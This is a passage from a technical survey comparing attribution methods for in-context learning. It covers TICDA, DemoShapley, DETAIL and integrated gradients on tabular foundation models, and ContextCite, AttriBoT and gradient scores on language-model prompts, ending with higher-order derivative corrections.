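| TabDPT: TICDA (self-influence) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| TabDPT: integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| TabDPT: DETAIL | −0.06 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| TabICLv2: leave-one-out | – | 0.80 | – |
| TabICLv2: TICDA (self-influence) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| TabICLv2: TICDA (query-influence) | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
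| TabICLv2: DemoShapley | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| TabICLv2: DETAIL | −0.11 | 0.37 | −0.07 |

Leave-one-out has no faithfulness figure because the other methods are compared against it. TICDA came close to it on both models, although DemoShapley came closer on TabDPT. Their difference on TabICLv2 is not statistically significant. These results are averages over datasets, and TICDA's faithfulness on TabICLv2 has a standard deviation of 0.21, so it was much lower on some tables.

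The planted errors make these correlations look better than they would on clean data. Deletion tends to rank corrupted rows above clean ones, so any method that finds corrupted rows will agree with it to some extent. If two rankings have label-error AUCs of $A_1$ and $A_2$ and are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is

$$12\,c\,(1-c)\,\big(A_1 - \tfrac12\big)\big(A_2 - \tfrac12\big),$$

where $c$ is the corrupted share. With $c = 0.2$, two perfect detectors would have a correlation of 0.48 even if they ordered the rows within each group at random. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average AUCs, so its values are approximate. TICDA's self-influence is well above them on both models. It therefore also does a reasonable job of ordering the clean rows, the corrupted rows or both.

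TICDA may have done worse on TabICLv2 because its surrogate leaves out all of that model's in-context layers, whereas on TabDPT it uses representations from after 16 of the 32 layers. Biloš and colleagues took the regression version of TabICLv2 and made attention uniform in one in-context layer at a time. The share of variance explained fell from 0.81 to 0.03 when they changed the first layer and to 0.19 when they changed the second, but stayed at 0.64 or more for each layer from the fourth onwards. Most of the row selection therefore seems to happen in the first two layers.

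### The weak competitors

Benihaddadene and colleagues designed TICDA and also ran the competing methods themselves, and their setup may partly explain each competitor's weak results. They gave DETAIL a strong ridge penalty, which can reverse its rankings, as in the nine-loan example. DETAIL's AUC of 0.37 on TabICLv2 is worse than guessing, and reversing the ranking would give 0.63. They could run only eight random orders for DemoShapley, so its estimates are very noisy.

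The poor result for integrated gradients is more surprising. A row's contributions add up to the difference between the prediction with the row and the prediction with padding in its place. If padding had the same effect as leaving the row out, this sum would exactly equal the row's leave-one-out effect.

A faithfulness of 0.20 therefore suggests that the model still treats the padding as a row, that 32 steps are too few to follow the path accurately, or that the two methods measured different outputs. The researchers integrated the gradient of the prediction but measured the effect of deletion on the loss. With these possible explanations, the result is poor evidence about gradients in general. Faithfulness also varied widely between tables, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

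### Running times

TICDA and DETAIL took between 1.88 and 2.74 seconds on average. The other three methods took 100 to 1,000 times as long, which would be 3 to 46 minutes. Integrated gradients, for example, needs 32 forward and backward passes for each row. In a separate test on TabICLv2, TICDA took 3.71 seconds for self-influence and 5.09 for query-influence, and the paper doesn't explain why these times are longer. Randomly projecting the representations from 512 to 102 dimensions saved only 0.2 seconds, with almost no loss of accuracy.

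A bank that checks a table of 4,096 loans once a year can wait 46 minutes for exact deletion effects. The fast scores matter more for larger tables. With ten times as many rows, there are ten times as many deletions, and each takes about a hundred times as long if attention takes up most of the computing time. Deleting each row in turn would take between two days and a month. But the benchmark has no contexts of that size, so TICDA's accuracy on them is unknown.

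### How an estimate can find errors better than deletion

On TabICLv2, TICDA found corrupted labels better than leave-one-out did, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.80. TICDA is meant to approximate leave-one-out, but it can still do better at this task because deleting a row measures how much the model relies on it, and a model may rely very little on a wrong label.

Suppose a clerk has entered a repaid loan as a default. The model gives this label a probability of 10% with the loan in the context and 9% without it, so deleting the loan raises the loss on its label by 0.11. For an unusual but correctly labeled loan, deletion lowers the label's probability from 60% to 50% and raises the loss by 0.18, so deletion ranks the correctly labeled loan as more suspicious. TICDA's self-influence is the leverage times the squared residual. If the surrogate made the same predictions as the model,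 the squared residuals would be in proportion to 0.81 for the clerk's error and 0.16 for the other loan. The error would then rank first unless its leverage was less than about a fifth of the other loan's.

Some evidence suggests that tabular foundation models discount wrong labels. When Qu and colleagues replaced up to half of the training labels in six datasets with random ones, TabICLv2 tended to lose less accuracy than methods based on decision trees. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) flipped up to 35% of the labels in synthetic tables of 6,000 rows, and TabPFN's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones did not decline. However, neither study measured the effect of deleting single rows, and on TabDPT, leave-one-out found errors slightly better than TICDA did.

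If the residual explains TICDA's advantage, a simpler method might work as well. Confident learning looks for labels that get a low probability from a model that hasn't seen them. An in-context learner could supply these probabilities in five forward passes, each predicting a fifth of the rows from the rest. Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, combined several kinds of error detector, but the combination only matched confident learning on average. Benihaddadene and colleagues did not include confident learning in their benchmark, so it doesn't show whether finding label errors requires an attribution method.

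### Scores for a particular prediction

Self-influence doesn't show which past loans led to an applicant's refusal, because it measures influence only on the prediction of each loan's own label. Query-influence measures influence on other predictions, but its faithfulness was only 0.33, compared with 0.67 for self-influence.

The meaning of the 0.33 depends on which deletion effects the researchers compared the scores with, but they don't specify the queries. They may have compared both scores with each row's effect on the loss for its own label. In that case, 0.33 doesn't measure the accuracy of query-influence, which estimates a different effect. When a row has a wrong label, the two effects often have opposite signs, because deleting the row makes its own label harder to predict but improves the predictions for similar rows. A positive correlation would then suggest that the researchers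 reversed the query-influence ranking, which is necessary when using it to find label errors.

They may instead have compared query-influence with deletion effects on the same queries. In that case, the correlation of 0.33 does measure query-influence's accuracy, which is low. Finding the corrupted rows would alone produce a correlation of about 0.21.

On either reading, the benchmark gives no good evidence that TICDA can rank loans by their influence on one applicant's refusal. Query-influence is also an average over many queries, so scores for single queries could be better or worse. A direct test would compute the correlation separately for each query, on tables with clean labels.

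### Choosing a smaller context

To curate the context, Benihaddadene and colleagues removed the rows with the lowest query-influence and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. They also tried an iterative version, TICDA-IT, which removes 5% of the rows, refits the surrogate and updates the ranking before removing more.

With 20% of the labels corrupted, TICDA-IT kept balanced accuracy at or above its full-context level. Ordinary TICDA fell below that level as more rows were removed, while leave-one-out worked well. With 40% corrupted, both versions of TICDA improved on the full context, with the best results after removing 40–45% of the rows, but leave-one-out no longer worked well. DemoShapley did about as well as random removal at both corruption levels, and integrated gradients and DETAIL made predictions much worse.

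DemoShapley failed here even though it had the highest faithfulness of any method on TabDPT. High agreement with deletion in the first test evidently doesn't guarantee a good choice of context. The average effect of one row on a validation set is small, and eight random orders may be too few to measure it.

Leave-one-out may have failed at 40% because wrong labels can support one another, so deleting only one of them has little effect. But ordinary TICDA also scores rows one at a time and still worked, so this can't be the whole explanation. Re-ranking after each removal helps because a row's influence depends on which other rows are left.

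The best results came after removing about as many rows as had wrong labels, which suggests that most of the gain came from removing planted errors. A bank with clean records might not gain anything. Rundel and colleagues improved TabPFN's predictions without planting errors, but they compared their chosen contexts with random ones of the same size, not with the full table.

Removing rows can also make predictions worse. In *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, selecting rows by attention weight raised the loss on one dataset of 900,000 rows from 0.015 to 0.230. That study also tried restoring the original class proportions after selection. Benihaddadene and colleagues report no such check, which matters because they measure balanced accuracy. If curation leaves a larger share of defaulted loans in the context, the model will predict default more often. This can raise balanced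 accuracy without making the model better at telling good loans from bad ones.

### Using one model's scores on another

A bank could save computation by scoring its loans with one model and using the curated data with another. To test whether this works, Benihaddadene and colleagues removed rows based on scores from TabICLv2 or TabDPT, then used the remaining rows as context for TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

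| Model making the predictions | Choice of rows to remove | None removed | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Random | 59.0 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 56.6 |
| TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 scores | 59.0 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| TabPFN-3 | TabDPT scores | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Random | 60.4 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | TabICLv2 scores | 60.4 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | TabDPT scores | 60.4 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 63.1 |

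Removing the first 10% of the rows accounts for most of the gain. The paper states that removing half the rows improves on the full context by over four points, but the gain is only 2.7 for TabPFN-3.5 with TabDPT's scores. The paper also doesn't give the share of corrupted labels in this test, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing them.

As with DETAIL's transfer to GPT-3.5, the scores may carry over simply because they pick out wrong labels, which hurt almost any model.

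### Choosing which rows to label

In active learning, a bank has many records without outcomes and can pay to have some labelled. TICDA estimates how much adding each record to the context would reduce the surrogate's loss on a validation set. Because the record's true label is unknown, the method tries every class and keeps the one that reduces the loss most. It then selects the records with the largest reductions.

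The researchers started with 32 labelled rows and added more in batches until half the pool had labels. They compared TICDA with random selection and with entropy sampling, which picks the rows where the model is least certain. They reported balanced accuracy averaged over the whole learning process.

| Method | Full budget, 27 datasets | Up to 512 labels, 23 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.2% | 66.4% |
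| Entropy sampling | 67.6% | 67.5% |
| TICDA | 68.4% | 69.0% |

TICDA's lead over entropy sampling is statistically significant, but TICDA used a labelled validation set that didn't count towards its budget and that the other methods did not have. This set held at least 32 rows, as many as the starting context. The average gives each doubling of the context equal weight, so going from 32 to 64 labels counts as much as going from 256 to 512. Extra labels are likely to help most at the start, so entropy sampling might have closed some of the gap if it could have added the validation rows to its context.

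### The missing test of a single backward pass

The benchmark does not include the simplest gradient score, the derivative of the loss with respect to a removal weight on each row. No published study appears to have tested the suggestion by Müller and colleagues by comparing this score with deletion on tables. Liaw and colleagues tested related estimates only on a small language model.

The closest work on tables is *The Standardization Trap* (Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan, 2026), by a team from Ekimetrics, the company behind TICDA. They computed the derivatives of predictions with respect to context labels in five tabular foundation models, including TabDPT and TabICLv2, using four regression datasets and contexts of 256 rows. They wanted to know whether each label has a fixed weight in the prediction, and did not compare the derivatives with the effects of removing rows.

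They found that changing one label changes the weights of the others. They measured how the label derivatives change and separated out the part that a model could produce by transforming each label on its own and adding up the results. The rest, which requires interaction between labels, averaged 63% of the departure from fixed weights. In copies of the networks with random parameters it was at most 3.4%, so the interaction seems to develop in training.

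A derivative therefore describes a row's influence only while the rest of the context stays much the same, which is another reason to recompute scores while removing many rows. Fixed weights can still be a fair approximation. Nguyen and colleagues fitted such weights to a model's predictions, and the weights explained a median of 72% of the variation when the labels changed by a realistic amount of noise and 48% when the labels were shuffled.

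Interaction might also explain why DemoShapley agreed with deletion much better on TabDPT than on TabICLv2. Shapley values and leave-one-out effects agree when points don't interact, and the remaining part averaged 40% for TabDPT and 63% for TabICLv2. This is only a hint, because it rests on two models and on interactions measured between labels rather than whole rows.

The study also identifies a problem for anyone who ranks rows by label derivatives. In regression, the software rescales the labels to a fixed mean and spread before the network receives them. The network therefore never receives a context in which only one label has changed, but an ordinary derivative describes exactly that change. Two networks can make identical predictions on all valid inputs and still have label derivatives that differ by

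$$c + k\,\tilde y_i,$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the rescaled label of row $i$, and $c$ and $k$ are arbitrary constants. The second term can change the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by considering only label changes that preserve the mean and spread. A removal weight doesn't change the labels, so it avoids this problem, although networks are not normally trained on partly removed rows either.

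Even a valid label derivative does not estimate the effect of removing a point. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) proved in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that, for trained models with common losses such as squared error, a training point's influence on a prediction equals the prediction's derivative with respect to the point's label, multiplied by the point's residual. To first order, deleting a point has the same effect as changing its label to the value the model predicts for it. If the model fits a loan's label perfectly, deleting the loan has no first-order effect, but correcting its label may have a large one.

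They checked this by changing the labels and refitting neural networks on up to a million rows. On three datasets, label derivatives explained at least 99% of the variation in the predictions, while influence scores did worse than predicting no variation. These networks learned by changing their weights, so the result may not apply to in-context learners. Still, it suggests multiplying label derivatives by residuals before comparing them with the effects of removal.

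The removal-weight score would be easy to test. The model in *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* already has a weight for each context row in every attention head of TabPFN-3.5, so one backward pass from the average validation loss would give the derivative with respect to every weight. A test could then compare these scores with the effects of deleting rows on the same loss, using contexts of a few thousand rows. Testing the scores on each row's own label would take a separate backward pass for every row, so the method suits context curation but is a poor match for the benchmark's label-error test.

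## How well do they work on language-model prompts?

On language-model prompts, unlike on tables, several studies have compared plain gradient scores with deletion. Some score demonstrations, as *DETAIL* and DemoShapley do. Others score sentences in passages that a search program retrieved for the model to use in its answer.

### From rows to text

A prompt usually has far fewer context points than a table. Questions from HotpotQA, a common test of reading comprehension, come with about 40 sentences of text on average, so exact leave-one-out takes about 40 forward passes, and using a gradient instead saves less time than it does on a table. With so few points, a single point can also receive most of the attention, and first-order scores are least accurate for such points.

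Order also matters. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the demonstrations to different places in the prompts of ten open models, which changed both predictions and accuracy, most of all in smaller models. Putting the demonstrations first raised accuracy by up to six points. Cutting a demonstration shifts the position of the later ones. Keeping its text in the prompt but blocking all attention to it avoids this, but most studies simply cut the text. A cut can also change what the remaining text means. If a prompt introduces John, then Charlie, and continues with "He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John.

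A row of a table can be a single vector inside the model, but a demonstration or sentence spans many tokens, and a backward pass gives a derivative for every number in every token's embedding. The most common way to combine them is the gradient norm,

$$G_i = \sum_{j \in i} \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{jk}}\right|,$$

where $F$ is the output, $j$ runs over the tokens of point $i$, and $e_{jk}$ is the $k$-th number in token $j$'s embedding. Like the label derivative in the three-point learner, it measures how much the output would respond if the content changed, which differs from the effect of removing it. It also has no sign, so a misleading passage can score as high as a helpful one, and long passages tend to score higher than short ones. Giving all the tokens of a point the same removal weight would avoid these problems, because its derivative adds up the tokens' positive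 and negative effects.

The output is a sequence as well. Studies of retrieved passages usually score the log-probability of the whole response $R$, given the context $C$ and the question $Q$:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) divides this sum by the number of tokens, which makes scores comparable between long and short outputs but doesn't change the ranking within one output. Scoring the whole response takes one backward pass, while scoring each statement separately takes one pass per statement.

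Each term in the sum also depends on what the model has already written. Suppose a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so deleting the source of the birth year may hardly change the probability of the second sentence.

### One decisive example among ambiguous ones

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested how well gradients identify the important examples in a prompt. They wrote prompts in which almost every example fits two rules and one example decides between them. For instance, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling the number of letters. Then "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", which only fits adding two. A good method should give this example the highest score, or at least one of the two highest,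 since the model has to compare it with another example to find the rule. With ten examples in the prompt, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time by the first standard and 20% by the second.

The researchers used five tasks of this kind and a sixth that only required looking up a pair in the prompt, with 360 prompts for each. They fine-tuned six open models with 2 to 27 billion weights on the tasks and kept only the prompts that a model answered correctly. They compared deletion (by blocking attention) with the gradient norm, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. For every method except integrated gradients, they scored the difference between the probability of the right answer and the probability of the answer that the other rule would give.

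Deletion generally found the decisive example more often than the other methods. Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm usually did best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Attention weights mostly failed. The design favours deletion, as the researchers acknowledge, because the rule is ambiguous without the example they planted.

Even so, deletion often missed the decisive example. To find out why, they removed that example and checked which rule Gemma-2-2B, one of the models, then followed.

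| The two rules | Correct without the example, first rule true | Correct without the example, second rule true | Deletion ranks the example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the letter in a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb ends in "-ing", or first word is "The" | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Contains an adjective, or is in title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

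On the first task, the model assumes a fixed position unless an example rules it out. Each rule is true in half of the prompts, so in half of them the model would have given the right answer without the example. If deletion guessed in those prompts and always found the example in the others, it would rank the example first 55% of the time, close to the measured 56%. These misses are arguably correct, because the example didn't change the answer. This explanation fits the last task less well, because the model's preference was about as weak as on the second task, but deletion found the example much less often.

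Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example helped most worked better on larger models, but worse as the number of examples grew. When Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B 50 or 100 examples instead of 10, the gradient methods kept their accuracy or improved, even though a random guess was less likely to be right. This agrees with the earlier result that first-order scores become more accurate as attention shares shrink. But the gradient norm doesn't estimate the effect of removing an example, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

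All the methods did badly when the model reasoned in writing before it answered. In a test with an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B, the gradient norm ranked the decisive example in the top two 37.6% of the time and deletion 17.4%, which is worse than guessing. Deletion assigned 82% of its total score to the model's own reasoning, because the final answer depended mainly on what the model had just written, the same problem as with the birth year and the age. Scoring the probability of the reasoning and the answer together would include the example's effect on the reasoning.

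### Integrated gradients and position

In the 2025 workshop paper *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, Datta, Wang and colleagues report that integrated gradients reliably capture how much individual demonstrations influence a prediction. They also find that later demonstrations generally receive higher scores, which agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients, and that the prompt's format affects how faithful the scores are.

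Ye and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients failed in their experiment because embeddings halfway between zero and a whole prompt may no longer represent the task, so derivatives there are not informative about it. For a single word such as "excellent", the points in between may still correspond to weaker words such as "good". Starting from the embedding of a padding token instead of zero gave even lower accuracy on Gemma-2-2B.

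Their results on position were also less uniform. On the task with verbs and objects, deletion and the gradient norm worked better when the decisive example came early in the prompt. On the look-up task, integrated gradients worked better when it came late. Late examples may score higher because the model relies on them more or because the attribution method favours them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods have systematic biases of their own. In one comparison, integrated gradients were more balanced across positions than plain gradients but favoured full stops over commas. Agreement with deletion at each position would be better evidence than a matching overall trend.

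Memory requirements limit further tests. For this reason, *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations, leaves out integrated gradients for language models with 7 billion or more weights.

### Choosing demonstrations with a first-order estimate

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, used gradients to predict what the model would do with a different prompt. They ran the model on an anchor prompt $S_0$ and computed the gradient of its output with respect to the embeddings $\phi(S_0)$. For any other prompt $S$, padded to the same length, they then estimated

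$$f(S) \approx f(S_0) + \nabla f(S_0) \cdot \big(\phi(S) - \phi(S_0)\big),$$

which takes no further run of the model. To choose demonstrations, they estimated the loss for 500 to 2,000 random prompts with three to eight demonstrations each. A demonstration's score is the average estimated loss of the prompts that contain it, and the method keeps those with the lowest scores.

In tests on film reviews, using prompts with 50 demonstrations, the error grew with the distance between the two prompts' embeddings. The table gives this distance relative to the length of the anchor's embedding vector.

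| Distance from the anchor | DeepSeek-7B | Llama-13B | CodeLlama-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20% | 0.21% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 25–30% | 0.51% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 35–40% | 1.40% | 0.37% | 0.30% |

These percentages are squared relative errors, so 1.40% corresponds to a typical error of about 12%, and 0.30% to about 5%. The paper's main claim of less than 1% error uses the same squared measure. A small error also doesn't guarantee that the estimates rank prompts correctly. If the true outputs varied by 5% from prompt to prompt, predicting the same number for all of them would give a squared error of only 0.25%.

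The selected demonstrations are better evidence that the estimates are useful. With DeepSeek-7B, the method had a higher F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) than the best competing method on all six datasets. The margin was 21 points on poem sentiment and 13 on modular addition, but only one or two on the other four. Replacing full runs of the model with estimates reduced the computation for several selection procedures by a factor of 6.7 to 37.7. On film reviews and a coin-flip task, the squared error of the estimated losses was below 1%.

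Around a single anchor, Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the output is linear in the embeddings, so it can't represent an interaction between two demonstrations, although they argue that selection should consider such interactions. The estimate also describes swapping one prompt for another of the same length, whereas a leave-one-out effect is the change in output when a demonstration is removed and the prompt gets shorter. None of these experiments measured leave-one-out effects.

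### ContextCite and random deletions

For retrieved passages, the main alternative to gradients is to delete many sentences at once. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, draw random subsets of the sentences, keeping each one with probability 1/2, and measure the probability $f(v)$ of the original response with only those sentences in the context. Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. They convert the probability to a logit, $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, which has no upper or lower limit, and fit a linear model to $M$ such runs:

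$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\operatorname{logit} f(v_m) - b - \sum_i w_i v_{mi}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The last term, a lasso penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero. It suits this problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, so 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

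If they were fitted to every subset without the penalty, these weights would be exactly the Banzhaf values of the logit, not leave-one-out effects. They should therefore handle two sentences with the same information better than leave-one-out does. The advantage fades with more copies, because the response changes only when all the copies are missing. If five sentences repeat the answer, only about one in 32 random subsets leaves out all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back a few runs to check whether the linear model predicts them.

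ContextCite was compared with several other methods on two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and three datasets of questions and news summaries. The two measures were the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and the linear datamodeling score for random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the gradient norm, attention weights, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out, and more runs improved it further. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

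The second measure favours ContextCite, because ContextCite's linear model is trained on the same kind of random deletion that the test uses. The first measure is fairer to the gradient norm. Leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method when a single sentence is removed, but it loses this advantage when several are removed together.

The researchers also tried variants of the gradient baseline. Summing the gradient's absolute values worked slightly better than taking the square root of the sum of squares, and gradient-times-input worked worse than the gradient norm. ContextCite's regression, which weights all subsets equally, found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few runs.

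The time each method takes depends on the length of the context. Articles in one of the datasets, TyDi QA, have 166 sentences on average, so leave-one-out takes 166 passes over almost the whole article, while ContextCite takes 32 passes over about half of it. If time is proportional to length, ContextCite takes about a tenth as long. A gradient takes only as long as two or three forward passes, so it is several times faster than ContextCite. Cohen-Wang and colleagues equate running ContextCite to generating the response 32 times. This probably overestimates the time it takes, because a model can score all the tokens of an existing response in parallel but has to generate them one after another.

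### AttriBoT and faster deletion

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) instead speeds up leave-one-out. Its first step is to store and reuse the keys and values of the text before each deletion. Each token in a language model attends only to earlier ones, so deleting sentence 30 doesn't change the keys and values of the first 29 sentences. Reusing them halves the computation in theory and made leave-one-out 1.6 times as fast in practice, with the same scores apart from rounding. Tabular models can't use this shortcut.

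The second step first measures the effect of deleting each paragraph, keeps the few paragraphs with the largest effects, and then deletes single sentences from this shorter context. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences, so deletion effects in these texts are close to additive within paragraphs.

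The third step measures the effects of the deletions on a smaller model, which only scores the large model's response and doesn't generate its own. Sentence scores from a model with 8 billion weights correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion model, and scores from a model with 1 billion weights correlated at 0.88. The small model can also be used to find sentences likely to have large effects, which are then measured on the large model. The ten highest-scoring sentences from the 8-billion model included 85% of those with unusually large effects on the 70-billion model.

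Together, these steps made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. Liu and colleagues compared methods on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They measured how well each method found the sentences or paragraphs whose deletion had an unusually large effect, and how much processor time it took. For the Llama model, AttriBoT was the most accurate at every level of computation, ahead of the gradient norm, attention weights, sentence similarity and ContextCite. For a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, attention weights were competitive. Using a small model from a different family reduced accuracy somewhat.

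Leave-one-out on the 1-billion-parameter model takes less computation than a gradient through the 70-billion-parameter model. With 40 sentences and stored keys and values, it takes about as much as 20 full forward passes through the small model, or between a tenth and a seventh of the computation for one forward and one backward pass through the large one. A gradient through the small model would take even less, but it would combine the small model's error with the gradient's.

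These comparisons also favour methods that estimate leave-one-out, because they use leave-one-out as the ground truth. ContextCite estimates a different quantity, so it can score lower for crediting repeated information that leave-one-out ignores. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the context before using their method.

### When the model already knows the answer

More recently, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested whether the scores are still reliable when the model could have answered without the passage. It tested four methods, none of which uses gradients: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM combines leave-one-out scores with a search through long contexts, and TokenShapley estimates Shapley-style values for tokens. The tests used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights.

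The researchers built contexts for 1,987 questions on computer security. Half of the passages came from documents they had used to fine-tune the model, and half from documents it had never seen. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B, the two rankings overlapped by 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most of the weight to the top positions. Passages that support the answer can lose almost all of their score once the model has learned their content.

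Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because users need to see the supporting passage to verify an answer. But if the model no longer relies on the passage, a small deletion effect describes the model correctly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already noted this behaviour, and they distinguish sources that cause a statement from those that support it. Ye and colleagues' results on default rules have the same explanation. A gradient norm might stay high for such a passage, because a contradictory edit could still change the answer, but this experiment didn't test that.

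### Do scoring choices explain the disagreements?

Across the studies, deletion finds influential text better than gradients do, at least when the test itself relies on deletion. The plain gradient norm matches or beats gradient-times-input on both planted examples and retrieved sentences. Attention weights work well for some models and badly for others.

The clearest conflict is over integrated gradients, which Datta and colleagues call reliable and Ye and colleagues found to be the weakest method. How Ye and colleagues combined tokens is unlikely to explain the disagreement. They repeated their experiment with the highest token score instead of the sum, and again after averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in an example, and the comparison between methods hardly changed. The choice mattered much only in the test with written reasoning, where the share of the integrated-gradients score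 that went to the reasoning fell from 43% with the sum to 8% with the maximum.

The choice of output is a more plausible reason. Ye and colleagues' other methods scored the right answer against the wrong one, but integrated gradients scored the right answer alone. Every example in the prompt makes a well-formed answer more likely, but only the decisive example separates the two rules. A score for the right answer alone may therefore mostly measure how much each example helps produce a well-formed answer. In the training-data experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues, subtracting the influence on a wrong answer also made a large difference for some properties. Repeating the test with the same contrast for integrated gradients would settle this.

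It matters less whether a study scores the probability, its logarithm or the logit. For a single response, switching between them multiplies all the gradient norms by the same factor and keeps the deletion effects in the same order, so neither ranking changes. But switching can change the results of integrated gradients and ContextCite, which combine outputs or derivatives from several inputs.

The gradient norm may do poorly on retrieved passages partly because sentences in an article vary widely in length, whereas Ye and colleagues' examples are short and similar in length. If every token had the same gradient, a sentence of 40 words would score four times as high as one of 10. Taking the square root of the sum of squares over each sentence would reduce this ratio to two, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that square-root norms worked slightly less well, so length is probably not the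 main problem.

Zhang and colleagues measured how close the predicted outputs are, not whether the method finds the right example, so the small errors they report don't contradict the poor rankings found elsewhere. None of these comparisons included the removal-weight score. Liaw and colleagues ran the closest test, on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

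## Why do gradients misjudge removal, and can higher derivatives fix it?

A first-order score takes the slope of the prediction while a data point is fully present and assumes that this slope stays the same until the point is gone. If the slope changes on the way, the score is wrong. Higher derivatives measure such changes: the second derivative is the rate at which the slope changes, the third is the rate at which the second changes, and so on. A Taylor series combines them into a formula for the whole path. With removal weight $w$ on one point and all the others fully present,

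$$f(w) = f(0) + c_1 w + c_2 w^2 + c_3 w^3 + \cdots,$$

where $c_r$ is the $r$-th derivative at $w=0$ divided by $r!$ (the product of the whole numbers up to $r$). At $w=1$ the point is gone, so the effect of removal is the sum of all the coefficients. The first-order score keeps $c_1$ and drops the rest.

### How much each derivative recovers

In the one-layer attention learner, fading out a point with attention share $p$ produces this fraction of the full removal effect:

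$$\frac{(1-p)\,w}{1-pw} = (1-p)\,\big(w + p\,w^2 + p^2 w^3 + \cdots\big).$$

At $w=1$, the first $N$ terms add up to $1-p^N$. With one derivative, this is the familiar factor $1-p$.

| Attention share | One derivative | Two | Four | Derivatives needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 99.99% | almost 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 64% | 87% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% | 34% | 44 |

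Each further derivative multiplies the remaining error by $p$, so the error starts largest and shrinks most slowly for the points with the most attention.

Adding the second derivative can correct a ranking. In the earlier example, first derivatives put two points with attention shares of 0.6 and 0.25 in the wrong order. The true effects of removing them are 0.375 and 0.25. Estimates that use both the first and second derivatives are 0.240 and 0.234, which are too small but in the right order.

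Adding higher derivatives does not always give the right answer within a reasonable number of terms. In the three-point learner, deleting point 1 makes the loss infinite if the true answer is 1. The predicted rise is 0.40 with one derivative and 1.20 with four, and it keeps growing slowly without limit as more are added. The error can also go the other way, as it did for the defaulted loan in the nine-loan example.

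Higher derivatives are useful only if they take less computation than deletion. Computing them for one point at a time doesn't help, because a single forward pass without that point gives the exact effect of removing it. Backpropagation gives the first derivatives for all points at once, but nobody knows an equally fast way to get all the higher derivatives.

### Stability

Liaw and colleagues estimate the higher terms for all points at once from runs in random directions. With $n$ points, the coefficients of degree $r$ form an array $T^{(r)}$ with $n^r$ entries. For $r=2$, the entry $T^{(2)}_{ii}$ describes how the effect of point $i$ curves as the point is gradually removed, and the other entries describe how pairs of points interact. Deleting point $i$ alone involves only the entries whose indices are all $i$, but runs in random directions mix all the entries. The method works if the arrays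 as a whole shrink quickly enough as $r$ grows.

This condition, called stability, comes from Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, a paper about training data. It requires that for every $B>0$ and every degree $r \ge 1$,

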